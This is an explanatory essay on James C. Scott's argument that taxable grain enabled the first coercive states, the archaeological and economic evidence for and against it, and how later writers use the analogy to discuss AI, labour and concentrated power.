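# James C. Scott's Against the Grain and the early grain state as an analogy for AI

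## What did Scott argue about grain and the first states?

The American political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that the first states depended on cereal crops because officials could see, measure and seize them. These states arose in Mesopotamia more than five thousand years ago, and Scott argued that they held much of their population by force. He taught at Yale University, directed its Agrarian Studies Program and died in July 2024 at 87, according to Political Science Now's *Renowned Sterling Professor Emeritus of Political Science James C. Scott Dies*. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite the book as an example of new technology that served a hierarchy. They also cite it as a precedent for governing AI through its computing power, which some of them think officials could count much as they once counted grain.

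Scott's central idea, legibility, comes from his earlier book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2024) names as his most influential. Legibility is how easily an authority can see, count and compare people, land or goods from the centre. Scott wrote in that book that the premodern state was "partially blind": it had no detailed map of its land and people, and no common measure for comparing the things it did know. Rulers have often tried to fix this by rearranging whatever they wanted to see. *Book Review* (2017), by the essayist Scott Alexander, retells an example from eighteenth-century Prussia, where foresters cleared the old woods and planted identical Norway spruces in an evenly spaced grid. An official could then estimate the timber by counting rows, but a forest of one species withstands ecological shocks less well than a mixed one.

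*Against the Grain* applies this idea to the first states. The book grew out of two lectures at Harvard in 2011. Scott had planned to update some old teaching notes for them, but found that archaeologists had overturned much of the material. He called the book "the work of an amateur". It contains no new evidence, and he offered its larger conclusions as provocations; specialists dispute several of them. Most of the book concerns southern Mesopotamia between 4000 and 2000 BCE, but Scott draws on China, Egypt, Greece and Rome where the Mesopotamian record is thin.

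### Four thousand years of farming without a state

Scott argues that the first states appeared thousands of years after people settled and began to grow crops. On the older account, people learned to farm, settled beside their fields and soon had a state. Scott places the first settled communities and the first cultivated plants roughly 12,000 years ago. The first small, walled, tax-collecting states appeared in the valley of the Tigris and Euphrates around 3100 BCE, more than four thousand years after settled life and domesticated crops. The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Elsewhere in the book, he dates the first states to 3200 or 3300 BCE and says that grain-growing towns of a thousand people or more preceded them by a little under two thousand years. Even this shorter gap is much too long to fit the older account.

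Scott treats statehood as a matter of degree, giving most weight to walls, tax collection and officials. By that test, Uruk, a city of between 25,000 and 50,000 people, was a state by 3200 BCE.

Before the first states, southern Mesopotamia was a marshy delta whose inhabitants lived on fish, birds, turtles, migrating gazelle and wild plants, as well as some grain. Some of their towns reached five thousand people with little or no farming. The inhabitants knew how to plant cereals but had good reason not to rely on them, since a household with many sources of food can survive the failure of one. Scott adds that nobody could have taxed this way of living, because the food came in at different seasons from different places and the whole community had access to it. Farming alone did not produce states, so Scott explains their rise by a narrower diet, dominated by one or two crops that an outsider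 could assess and take.

### Why a tax collector prefers barley

Scott looks at crops as an ancient tax official would and argues that only the cereal grains are at once "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable, and 'rationable'".

Grain is visible because it grows above ground, where a farmer can hardly hide it. It also ripens at about the same time across the field, which botanists call determinate ripening, so a collector who comes in the right week can see the year's whole crop. Visibility makes the crop assessable. An official who knows the soil and its usual yield can set the tax before the harvest, then correct the figure by cutting a sample patch. Grain is also divisible by weight or volume, so he can take an exact share, such as a fifth or a tenth. The collector of the medieval tithe took every tenth sheaf.

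Once a state has collected grain, it can store, transport and ration it. Grain keeps well, so a ruler can hold it back for a siege or a famine. It has more value for its weight and bulk than almost any other food, which makes more distant villages worth taxing. Scott puts the practical limit for carts on flat ground at about 48 kilometres. Boats could carry grain much further. By one account of the Third Dynasty of Ur, a centralised kingdom of the late third millennium BCE, barges carried half of the region's barley harvest to royal depots. Grain is also "rationable", meaning that officials can hand it out in equal portions. The lowest class of labourers in the city of Umma received almost exactly two litres of barley a day, probably in the rough bevelled bowls that archaeologists find by the thousand.

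Some of the properties on the list make grain legible, while others increase its appropriability, meaning how easily a ruler, tax collector or thief can take a good from the person who produced it. The two differ because an official may be able to see a crop but have no practical way to carry it off.

Cassava, a starchy tropical root, fails on both counts. It ripens in about a year, but growers can leave it in the soil for another year or two and dig it up as they need it. The collector has to dig it up root by root, and a heavy cartload is worth little. Lentils are much closer to grain, because they dry and keep well and divide as finely as barley. But the plants bear over a long period, and the household picks as it goes. If the collector comes early, most of the crop is unripe, and by the time it has all ripened the family has eaten, hidden or sold most of it.

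Suppose three villages each produce 100 units of food a year and owe 20 of them in tax. The tax collector can spend one day in each village. In the barley village, he arrives just after the harvest, when the whole crop lies in sheaves, and takes the full 20 units. In the cassava village, the crop is underground, and his men can dig up only 6 units in a day. In the lentil village, 10 units ripen each week for ten weeks, and the villagers eat, sell or hide each week's picking before the next, so he finds only 10 units and takes them all.

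| Village | Yearly output | Tax due | Food within reach that day | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Cassava | 100 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Lentil | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The villages are equally rich. The collector could get his 20 units from any of them, but the cassava would take four days of digging, and the lentils would take ten weekly visits to collect a fifth of each picking. Scott's argument is about how much work it takes to collect a crop, not how well it feeds people. He points out that many of the crops that never supported a state yield more calories per field than wheat or barley.

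Scott applies the same reasoning to other kinds of wealth. Ottoman officials tried to tax herders at lambing and shearing, the one time of year when the herds stopped moving, and found even that difficult. Chinese officials distrusted merchants partly because merchants, unlike rice planters, could hide their wealth.

### The limits of the claim

Scott argues that early states needed grain and rich soil but that these were not enough, since plenty of people farmed irrigated fields without a state. Something also had to bring farmers together and limit their other ways of getting food. For Mesopotamia, he draws on an explanation from the archaeologist Hans Nissen. Between about 3500 and 2500 BCE, the climate dried and the Euphrates carried less water. People crowded along the remaining channels and depended more on irrigated grain and less on hunting and foraging, so would-be rulers found a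 population already gathered in one area.

The Inka of the Andes are a partial exception, since they relied on potatoes as well as maize, although maize seems to have been the main tax crop. Scott also asks why, if early farmers bred cereals to ripen all at once, they could not have done the same with lentils, but he leaves the question open.

Grain did not guarantee tax revenue. Farmers secretly harvested part of the crop early. Fields sown at different times also ripened at different times, which made the tax harder to collect, so rulers ordered whole districts to plant together where they could. Scott stresses that rulers often ordered people to grow cereals, while people who wanted to stay out of reach chose roots and shifting plots. He had argued this at length for upland Southeast Asia in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Grain and states must therefore have occurred together partly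 because states made people grow grain, which complicates his own heading, "Grains Make States".

### Captives, walls and lists

Fertile land was worth nothing to a ruler without people to work it. Scott argues that a farming family with enough to eat has little reason to grow more, so it produces a surplus only when someone forces it to. Following the economist Ester Boserup, he holds that the method of compulsion depends on how much land is free. Hunger drives the landless to work when every field has an owner, but if people can still leave for the marshes or take up herding, a ruler has to hold them in bondage. Scott thinks the grain tax was rarely below a fifth of the harvest, though he infers this from agrarian history in general and has no Mesopotamian figure. States also imposed forced labour and conscription.

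Early states therefore sought unfree labour, meaning work by people who were not allowed to leave, such as slaves, war captives, bound debtors and conscripted subjects. Armies in the region fought more for captives than for territory, often in small campaigns against independent communities nearby. Scott reports that as many as 9,000 women made textiles in Uruk's state workshops. That many women would be at least a fifth of the city's population, which was 40,000 to 45,000 around 3000 BCE. Most sources describe them as slaves, but some may have been debtors, widows or foundlings, so the figure is better evidence of dependence than of strict slavery.

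Scott acknowledges that most scholars of Mesopotamia regard slavery as a minor part of its economy, and he concedes that the evidence is scarce. But he argues that even a modest number of captives could have been vital if they dug canals and built walls, work that would otherwise have driven ordinary subjects to flee or rebel.

By the middle of the third millennium BCE, most towns on the Mesopotamian plain had walls. Scott grants that farmers had every reason to want them, to protect their families and granaries from raiders. He suggests the walls were also meant to keep taxpayers in, a purpose that Owen Lattimore, a historian of China's frontiers, had proposed for the Great Wall. Whether they served that purpose depends on whether people were trying to leave. As evidence that they were, Scott cites Old Babylonian legal codes, which repeatedly mention runaways. The code of Hammurabi, for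 example, punishes anyone who helps a slave escape. But these codes date from more than a thousand years after the first states, and Scott calls it "highly questionable" to read the later evidence on slavery back into the Uruk period. He is less cautious about the general picture, and in an endnote he describes the state as having begun as a "protection racket" run by whichever band of robbers had beaten the others.

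A ruler cannot keep track of several thousand taxpayers from memory. The oldest administrative tablets from Uruk, from about 3300 to 3100 BCE, are mostly lists. Their most common subject is barley, recorded as rations and taxes, followed by war captives and slaves. Mesopotamian scribes used writing essentially for bookkeeping for more than five hundred years before they wrote down myths or hymns. At Umma, officials set out to count the population by place, age and sex to assign taxes, labour and military service. Scott treats such records as evidence of what officials wanted to know, which may differ from what they knew, since clerks in every bureaucracy forge and neglect records.

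### Why Scott praised collapse

Few of these states lasted. The Third Dynasty of Ur was unusually stable, with five kings in about a century. China's Qin dynasty, which standardised the script, weights and measures, fell after fifteen years. Scott traces much of this fragility to the same concentration of people and crops that made taxation possible. Crowding spread disease, although he admits that epidemics leave little archaeological evidence. Irrigation left salt in the soil and lowered yields, and logging upstream brought silt and floods.

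Rulers made crises worse by taking the most from the nearest farmers, because grain from further away cost too much to move. They also knew only roughly how large the harvest was. Suppose a village needs 75 units of food to live and owes a fixed levy of 20. A harvest of 100 leaves it 80, which is enough, but a harvest of 80 leaves it only 60, and its people starve or flee.

Scott therefore did not assume that the fall of a capital was a disaster. He argued that a large, brittle kingdom had often broken up into its smaller settlements, and that its subjects had moved away to escape taxes, conscription and epidemics. After Ur fell around 2000 BCE, the Amorite rulers who followed seem to have abolished most taxes and forced labour.

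The suggestion that life improved after early states collapsed is the most speculative part of the book. Few records survive from these periods, which is why historians call them dark ages and why it is hard to show that life improved. Scott himself cites an estimate that the population of the southern Levant fell to between a tenth and a twentieth of its earlier level. He finds no sign of a massacre, but he allows that drought or disease may have killed many people in the region after Ur's fall, and it is hard to explain such a large drop as people escaping the state. He has better support for his smaller claim that nobody can tell from a ruined palace and an abandoned archive that ordinary people were worse off.

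## Do archaeology and economics support Scott's account?

Scott claimed that taxable grain caused states to form, that early states rested mainly on coercion, and that the Mesopotamian pattern holds elsewhere. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Economists have tested the claim about grain on hundreds of societies. They have also used river shifts in ancient Iraq to study whether the first governments exploited their subjects or served them. Archaeologists responded to Scott in a November 2019 symposium on the book in the *Cambridge Archaeological Journal*, which included comments from ten scholars and a reply from Scott.

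### Did taxable grain cause states?

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019) argues that states formed where people lived on food that somebody could take from them, so what mattered was the food's appropriability rather than the land's productivity. The usual explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and the surplus fed rulers, soldiers and officials. If so, states should have formed where the land was most productive. Three of the paper's four economists published a later version in 2022.

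They doubt that a food surplus lasts long. Hunter-gatherers also became more productive over time, and their numbers apparently grew until the gain was gone. But a tax can create a surplus where there was none. Suppose 100 farmers grow 100 units of grain a year and need one unit each. If a ruler takes 10 units a year, some of the farmers starve or leave, and those who remain have more land each. The population settles at 80 people, who grow 90 units, eat 80 and hand over 10. The ruler could not do this to cassava growers, even if they grew more than they needed, because cassava rots soon after harvest.

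The economists quote Scott's remark that history records "no cassava states", but say he never questioned the surplus theory. This is a little unfair, since he too thought farmers produced a surplus only when someone forced them to.

Rulers also made people grow grain, so finding states and grain together would not show that grain led to states. Mayshar and colleagues therefore looked at how well different crops grow in the local climate without irrigation, which no ruler could change. They used estimates from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization to calculate how many more calories per hectare the best cereal yields than the best root or tuber. This "cereal advantage" predicts fairly well which societies grew cereals. They then tested whether societies that grew cereals because of their climate also had more layers of government.

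Their main source is the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of 1,267 pre-industrial societies compiled by George Murdock. It ranks political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Growing cereals as the main crop raised a society by about 1.2 levels, or 0.9 after allowing for differences between continents. A large chiefdom and a state are one level apart. Societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that did not farm.

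The atlas is poor evidence about antiquity, because 94 per cent of its descriptions date from the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth. The economists ran further tests on older periods:

| Data | How they identified cereal areas | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 159 modern countries' territories in AD 450 | Wild relatives of cereals grew there, but none of tubers | Score for government above the tribe (0 to 1) about 0.5 higher; the average was 0.38 |
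| The same territories over the last millennium | Cereals gained on tubers when crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492 | Hierarchy grew where cereals gained; higher yields in general had no such effect |
| About 4,100 prehistoric sites | Farming there probably began with cereals | More traces of complex societies after farming began, but only in cereal areas |

The spread of crops across the Atlantic gives the best evidence of cause and effect. Researchers can follow the same places over time, so fixed features such as terrain cannot explain why a territory's government changed. Colonisation happened in the same centuries, but Mayshar and colleagues report that it does not explain the result.

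The economists' data suggest that food supply alone does not explain why some places developed more hierarchy than others. A simpler explanation than Scott's is that grain won because it fed more people per unit of land, and crowded places then developed governments for other reasons. This is plausible, since the best of eleven cereals yields more calories than the best tuber on about 99 per cent of the economists' map. (Scott's remark that many stateless crops out-yield grain was about wheat and barley only.) But suppose the best cereal yields 10 units per hectare in two districts, while tubers yield 4 in the first and 8 in the second. Cereals can feed equally many people in both, but farmers in the second have a decent alternative that is hard to tax. If only the food supply mattered, the districts should have similar governments. In the data, districts like the first tend to have more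 hierarchy.

That is good, though not conclusive, evidence against the simpler explanation. Cereal advantage and total productivity have a correlation of just under 0.8, so it is hard to separate their effects statistically. In one version of the test, which does not allow for differences between continents, the effect of cereals is no longer distinguishable from zero. Tuber farming is also concentrated in the tropics, where diseases differ. But the effect of cereals remains when the economists allow for rainfall, temperature and population density.

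Even if cereals did cause hierarchy, taxation may not have been the reason. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that stored grain could have led to communal granaries that needed a manager, to trade that needed laws, or to wars of conquest. Their direct evidence on taxes covers only 56 societies. Cereal growers in that sample paid heavier taxes, but the link weakens after accounting for differences between continents. They also found more hierarchy in societies that relied more on herding. This fits a general theory about seizable food better than a theory about grain, and it seems to conflict with Scott's view that herders were hard to tax.

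Archaeologists also raised the problem that the record may exaggerate how much grain people ate. Charred grains survive well and are easy to identify, while mashed and roasted tubers mostly disappear. Jade d'Alpoim Guedes (2019), in *An Archaeobotanical Perspective on the Relationship between Grain Crops, Non-Grain Crops and States*, accepts that cereals are easier to tax but doubts that they mattered as much as Scott thought. The Maya relied on cassava and the rainforest breadnut while their states were forming, and isotopic evidence from several Maya sites shows no clear rise in how much maize people ate over that time. She also thinks Scott underrated how well non-grain crops could be stored. Cassava kept for up to sixteen weeks in Maya storage chambers, and Andean farmers freeze-dried potatoes.

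These examples show that people in early states ate tubers, but Scott's claim was about what rulers could tax. A state's people could live on cassava while its rulers taxed only maize.

The archaeologist Rod Campbell raises an objection that is harder to answer. He points out that many early states collected labour instead of crops. A ruler who makes his subjects work on his own land has to count people rather than crops, and he can have them plant lentils or tubers. Scott could reply that the ruler must still store the harvest and feed the workers, which is easier with grain. But then it hardly matters that grain is easy to see in a farmer's field, and that legibility was central to Scott's argument.

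Grain also cannot explain why states arose when they did, because farming began long before the first states. Samuel Moyn, who reviewed the book for The Nation in 2017, thinks this gap undermines Scott's whole outlook. He argues that if people had farming and towns for so long without a state, the benefits of civilisation can be separated from the state's cruelties, and Scott had no reason to condemn them together. This objection weakens Scott's moral argument more than his causal one, because he never said that grain was enough to produce a state. But the causal argument still needs a trigger, and Scott's was the drying climate. The archaeologist Guy Middleton called that explanation "somewhat deterministic" in a 2019 review in the *American Journal of Archaeology*.

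### Did early states rest mainly on coercion?

In *The Economic Origins of Government*, Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) tested whether a river shift led to the formation of states, and their results point away from coercion. Around 2850 BCE a flood broke the natural banks of the river in southern Iraq, and parts of the river moved 30 to 40 kilometres. Farmers who had watered their fields straight from the river now needed long canals, which no single village could build.

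One kind of theory holds that rulers founded states to extract wealth. If so, new states should have appeared where the river still ran, because there was still a harvest to take. Theories that communities founded states to solve shared problems would predict new states where the river had moved away.

Allen and colleagues compared five-by-five-kilometre squares of the plain that lost their river with squares whose water supply had not changed. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, at a time when about 24 per cent of squares belonged to one. Almost all of the increase came from new states such as Nippur, Adab and Umma, not from old ones expanding. Canals became 12 points more likely, and a defensive wall around the nearest city 11 points more likely. The effect was large where one canal could serve a line of villages, but there was no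 effect where each village needed its own canal.

Allen and colleagues searched 5,885 clay tablets from the period and found more mentions of the heads of extended families once states had formed. In their view, a ruler had no direct power over individuals and relied on these family heads to supply labour and tribute. This differs greatly from Scott's account, in which officials count and ration their subjects.

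But the study does not show that the first states were voluntary. The river moved about 350 years after Uruk had become a state by Scott's test, and five cities in the area already had palaces or temples from which to govern. The result therefore concerns later states, and it is based on one flood and a few cities.

Some of the measurements also assume what they are meant to test. Allen and colleagues count city walls as a public service, whereas Scott suspected that walls also kept taxpayers in. They treat any tablets found in a city as a sign of tribute, but a receipt for barley does not show whether the farmer handed it over willingly. A ruler who wanted to exploit farmers might well dig a canal for them, to restore the harvest and to control their water. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued that states became repressive where they ran large irrigation systems. The study also cannot show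 whether the type of crop mattered, because barley was the main crop across the whole plain.

Allen and colleagues accept that a government set up to coordinate can later use its power to exploit people. They note that historians think assemblies faded and slavery became more important from about 2000 BCE. Much of Scott's best evidence for coercion, including the laws about runaways, comes from around then or later, so both accounts could be right about different centuries.

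They could also be right about different people in the same city. Household heads may have debated as equals in an assembly while they held other people by force. *The Origins of States*, a blog post about research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, makes this point. Schönholzer and François found that states formed faster in rich environments that were hard to leave, and that where they formed did not depend on the type of crop. The post praises their work but objects to the choice between "coordination" and "compulsion", because that choice leaves out captured slaves and concubines.

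Archaeologists disagree about how harsh early states were. Middleton, whose review is largely favourable, agrees with Scott that rulers had a vital interest in stopping people from leaving, and that the fall of a state may have been good for many of its subjects. Campbell complains that Scott treats every state as a parasite. Scott bases his general description of early states mainly on the Third Dynasty of Ur and the Qin, which Campbell considers two of the most nearly totalitarian governments of the ancient world.

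Whether early states left people worse off also depends on what they would have faced without one. Moyn observes that war and slavery were already common among hunter-gatherers, which Scott mentions only in passing. Mayshar and colleagues built a mathematical model in which stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors. In this model, even a selfish ruler leaves farmers better off, because he keeps the bandits away and can commit to a lower tax rate. The economists offer no evidence that bandits were a serious threat, so the model shows only that a state could have begun as the protection racket Scott described and still have been better for farmers than no state.

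### Does the pattern hold outside Mesopotamia?

Scott wanted his history to explain more than one river valley. Wynne-Jones (2019), in *On Inclusions and Exclusions*, describes *Against the Grain* as an attempt to help explain present concerns through deep links between settlement, farming and state control. This only works if the links are general.

China is the best documented case against Scott's account. Campbell argues that Scott could use the Qin only by ignoring the two thousand years of complex societies that came before it. Chinese farmers had domesticated millet thousands of years before large cities appeared. When cities and states began to grow quickly, at the end of the third millennium BCE, farmers were adding rice, wheat, soybeans and new kinds of livestock. On Scott's account, the range of food should have narrowed as states formed, but in China it widened. Scott also makes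 walls one of his main signs of a state, but Campbell names two great early centres without them, Anyang in China and Teotihuacan in Mexico.

D'Alpoim Guedes found no clear line between grain states and grainless outsiders. Wheat and barley became major foods on the Tibetan plateau during the second millennium BCE, including in places that no state controlled, and herders there traded for them. Recent research suggests that the Ifugao of the Philippines adopted intensive wet-rice farming and that this helped them resist the Spanish. Scott would have expected them to take up root crops and shifting cultivation instead. Inside states, farmers often grew much more than grain. Rice paddies in East and Southeast Asia also supply fish, ducks and wild plants, and farmers on the Chengdu plain in China follow their summer rice with winter vegetables and oil crops.

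Joshua Wright (2019), in *Against the Mane*, argues that Scott ties the state so closely to grain, walls and tax collection that herding societies, such as the nomads of the Eurasian steppe, can only count as "barbarians", whatever their political organisation. If he is right, the claim that states depended on grain is partly true by definition. The statistical work avoids this problem because the *Ethnographic Atlas* ranks societies by their levels of authority, not by what they ate.

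Critics have also suggested that Scott formed his model before he applied it to early states. Stark (2019), in *Going Against Whose Grain*, notes that the book draws on his career studying Southeast Asia. Campbell thinks the single-crop state in *Against the Grain* is the modern planning state of Scott's earlier work, projected onto antiquity. The model's origin does not make it false, but it helps explain why Scott chose his examples.

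Scott (2019), in *Response*, took the criticism with good humour. He had expected archaeologists to resent a "rank amateur" working in their field. He admitted to "perhaps a life-threatening wound or two" but thought that much of his argument had survived, though he said one or two of the commentators believed they had refuted it.

### How well does each claim hold up?

Scott's claim about grain holds up best, though in a weaker form than "Grains Make States". Cereals probably made states more likely, and their yields alone do not explain why. But nobody has shown that taxation was the main link between cereals and states, and the economists' evidence supports appropriability more than legibility. Rulers' ability to store grain and carry it off may have mattered more than their ability to see it growing.

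The evidence does not establish that the first states depended mainly on coercion. Early Mesopotamia had captives and forced labour, but people there also cooperated over water. Scott's case is much stronger for later centuries than for the period when states began.

Beyond Mesopotamia, cereals and hierarchy are statistically correlated across many societies. But Scott's fuller picture, of a walled state that lives on one or two crops and taxes them at harvest, fits only some early states, and several of the largest are among the exceptions.

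## How are early grain states used to warn that AI may serve a hierarchy?

The fullest version of this warning comes from *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and does not rest on Scott's theory of taxation. The book's fourth chapter, "Cultivating Misery", argues that new farming techniques repeatedly made societies more productive but left most farmers poor, because a powerful few decided how to use them. Its examples include the early grain states, medieval watermills, the enclosure of English common land and the American cotton gin. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that AI will follow the same pattern.

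### A better crop and a poorer farmer

Acemoglu and Johnson count cereals as a technical advance because grain from distant fields could feed a city. By their figures, no town in the Fertile Crescent had more than 8,000 people before Uruk rose about five thousand years ago, and Babylon had 150,000 by about 500 BCE.

The rulers of these cities took most of the gains. Egypt's elite had doctors and travelled in comfort, while its peasants suffered from parasitic worms, tuberculosis and hernias, and risked a beating if they did not pay their taxes.

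The book also compares grain farmers under the early states with the foragers who came before them. Foragers worked about five hours a day, and farmers more than ten. Farmers were four or five inches shorter, with worse teeth and more bone damage. Life expectancy at birth was between 21 and 37 years for foragers and about 19 for farmers.

The working hours are the least certain of these figures. The belief that foragers had an easy life owes much to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who in 1966 called them the "original affluent society". *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019) found longer hours in small-scale societies, not all of them foragers. Where people did little work for the market, men worked about 45 hours a week and women about 55, or between six and eight hours every day. Bhui pointed out in an MIT Sloan article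 that some influential earlier studies had left out housework and food processing.

Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) made a more informative comparison, between people who differ mainly in how much they farm. Their paper, *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, covers the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the northern Philippines. They visited ten camps and recorded everyone's activity four times a day. Adults had less leisure in the camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work, and women accounted for most of the difference. The Boar (2019), a student newspaper, reports estimates of 20 hours of work a week for foragers and 30 for farmers.

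That is 50 per cent more, not double, and it counts only work outside the camp. With chores and childcare included, the average Agta adult was busy for about 65 per cent of daylight, or nearly eight hours of a twelve-hour day. Dyble and colleagues also warn against applying their results to prehistory. The Agta trade about a quarter of the food they forage, and those who farm mostly work in other people's rice fields. Wet rice also yields much more than early crops did, so the first farmers may have had to work harder for their food.

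The evidence on height is stronger. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a review that found declining height in 14 separate analyses that together covered much of the world. In some regions, however, height stayed level or rose. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (2016), Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock measured 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. Early farmers there showed signs of stunted growth, and their descendants took about 6,000 years to recover.

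But shorter people did not necessarily have harder lives. DNA evidence in *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) suggests that Europe's hunter-gatherers were genetically taller than its first farmers, so ancestry explains part of the height gap there. In many regions, people were already getting shorter before they began farming, according to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (2023). Farming women also had more children, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) suggests that their bodies may have used energy for childbearing instead of growth.

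Higher birth rates also make life expectancy hard to estimate. Researchers estimate it from skeletons, and in a fast-growing population more of the dead are children. This lowers the average age at death even if nobody's chances of survival have changed. The book's own life expectancy ranges nearly meet, at 21 and 19 years. Still, the Agta evidence is consistent with the book, since the more settled and agricultural camps had worse health and more child deaths.

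Most early farmers were therefore probably worse off than foragers, though by less than the book's figures imply. This does not show that rulers were to blame, because people grew shorter when they took up farming, which in Mesopotamia happened thousands of years before the first states. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) attributes the decline to famine, a narrower diet and the diseases of settled life, all of which could harm farmers who paid no tax. Measuring what rulers took would require comparing grain farmers inside a state with those outside it. The book compares farmers with foragers, so its figures combine the effects of farming and of being ruled.

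### Where Acemoglu and Johnson part from Scott

Acemoglu and Johnson draw little directly from Scott. They do not name him in their passages on grain, and they give *Against the Grain* one sentence in their notes to the chapter, where they call its material "informative on some grains". They credit their main ideas to the historian Robert Brenner, who wrote about lords and peasants, and to a model by Acemoglu and the economist Alexander Wolitzky. They add that they know of no other work showing how farming technology could make people poorer depending on who held power. This is ungenerous to Scott, who had made a similar argument six years earlier.

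Scott stressed the force that rulers used, while Acemoglu and Johnson think that rulers relied mostly on persuasion from day to day and kept force in reserve. Their main example is the Great Pyramid, which a rotating workforce of 25,000 built in about twenty years. They report that the builders earned decent wages and ate beef, and that many were skilled craftsmen, although historians once assumed that overseers forced them to work. The surviving records of one work gang contain no mention of punishment. Acemoglu and Johnson think religion helped convince Egyptians that serving the pharaoh was right, or at least unavoidable.

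The pyramids are weaker evidence than they seem. Peasants supplied the builders' food, and the book itself says that those who withheld their taxes could expect a beating. Some specialists think that ordinary builders also owed forced labour. Official work records are unlikely to contain complaints about it.

The model behind the chapter is closer to Scott's argument than the discussion of persuasion suggests. When workers become more productive, their employer can pay them more or spend the extra money on guards. The employer's choice depends partly on whether the workers could run away and make a living elsewhere. Scott made the same point about farmers who lived within reach of the marshes.

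Acemoglu and Johnson also insist that hierarchy was a choice and that grain did not dictate it. At Çatalhöyük, an early farming town in what is now Turkey, people lived for more than a thousand years in similar houses with no clear sign of a ruling class. But they also ate wild plants and game, so Scott would not have expected a state there. The Indus Valley is a harder case for him, because it had cereals and large cities, yet archaeologists have found much less sign of hierarchy there than in Egypt or Mesopotamia. But Scott did not think that grain alone was enough to produce a state either.

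### From grain to AI

Whether hierarchy in early grain states was a choice matters for AI, because if a technology's properties determined who gained from it, trying to steer it would be largely pointless. Acemoglu and Johnson think that people can steer technology, and that a small group of technology companies now does most of the steering.

Acemoglu and Johnson reject the assumption that higher productivity raises wages by itself, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". If ten workers make 100 units a day and a machine replaces five of them without changing output, output per worker doubles from 10 units to 20, but the employer has no obvious reason to pay the remaining five more. If the machine makes the product much cheaper, sales may grow and the firm may hire again. Acemoglu and Johnson call automation that replaces workers but saves almost nothing "so-so automation", and their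 examples include self-checkout tills.

AI can also shift power directly. An employer who can use AI to watch workers more closely has less need to win their goodwill with higher pay, and a government can use it to censor its critics. Acemoglu and Johnson want to redirect research towards tools that make workers more capable and create new tasks for them. Johnson has also supported a tax on computing power.

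They thought that AI "does not seem to be advancing so much that it will create mass ..." (quoted in Carvalho 2025, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*). That judgement now looks much less plausible. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, could already point to an OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed 89 per cent of human competitors at coding. AI has advanced a long way since, so the book's warning now has to cover a much more capable technology than they had in mind.

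Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at Cambridge, puts more weight on the resource itself. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) uses "Goliath" for a society made up of hierarchies that people enforce with violence. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification, he named three conditions that produce one:

- a "lootable" resource, which others can easily see, steal and store, such as grain
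- weapons that a small group can keep to itself, such as bronze swords and axes
- "caged land", which people cannot easily leave

New Guinea is his main contrast. People there began farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro. They never formed a state, even after the sweet potato arrived in the seventeenth century and the population boomed. Kemp's list can explain why many grain farmers had no rulers, which grain alone cannot. But because the list has three conditions, it is also easier to fit to any case after the fact.

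Kemp treats personal data as a modern lootable resource. Companies can see and store data, but a person still has their browsing history after a company copies it, whereas a farmer who gives up a fifth of the barley harvest has less to eat. Data are valuable largely because they reveal what people do and want, which makes them more like a scribe's list of taxpayers than the grain in the storehouse. The comparison therefore works better for legibility than for appropriability.

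### Rulers who need no workers

The analogy is weakest on labour. Early rulers needed workers so badly that they fought wars for captives, and workers in later societies could sometimes exploit such a need. After the Black Death killed much of England's population, labourers demanded higher wages, and Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to hold wages down.

AI could end that dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that modern states serve their citizens largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. Kulveit and colleagues add that distributing AI's profits as welfare would not restore the balance, because citizens would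 depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with feudalism. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and run its household. The family no longer needs workers or customers, and since it buys and sells nothing, the state has no transactions to tax. Carvalho calls this an unlikely extreme, but thinks it is serious enough to plan for.

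Neither work draws on the early grain states, which complicate the argument. Ur needed its labourers and fed them, but did not let them govern. A ruler who needs workers has reason to keep them both alive and captive. Workers get better terms only if they can leave, refuse or rebel. A ruler with sufficiently capable machines would have less use for captives, but would also lose little if people left or starved. The early states are therefore a precedent for exploitation, while Carvalho, like Kulveit and colleagues, mainly fears neglect.

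Oil states are a closer precedent for governments neglecting their citizens, because they get more of their revenue from oil than from taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The two monarchies show that a government with its own income can keep its people comfortable while giving them little political power. But they still need people to staff their armies and police, so they cannot show what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

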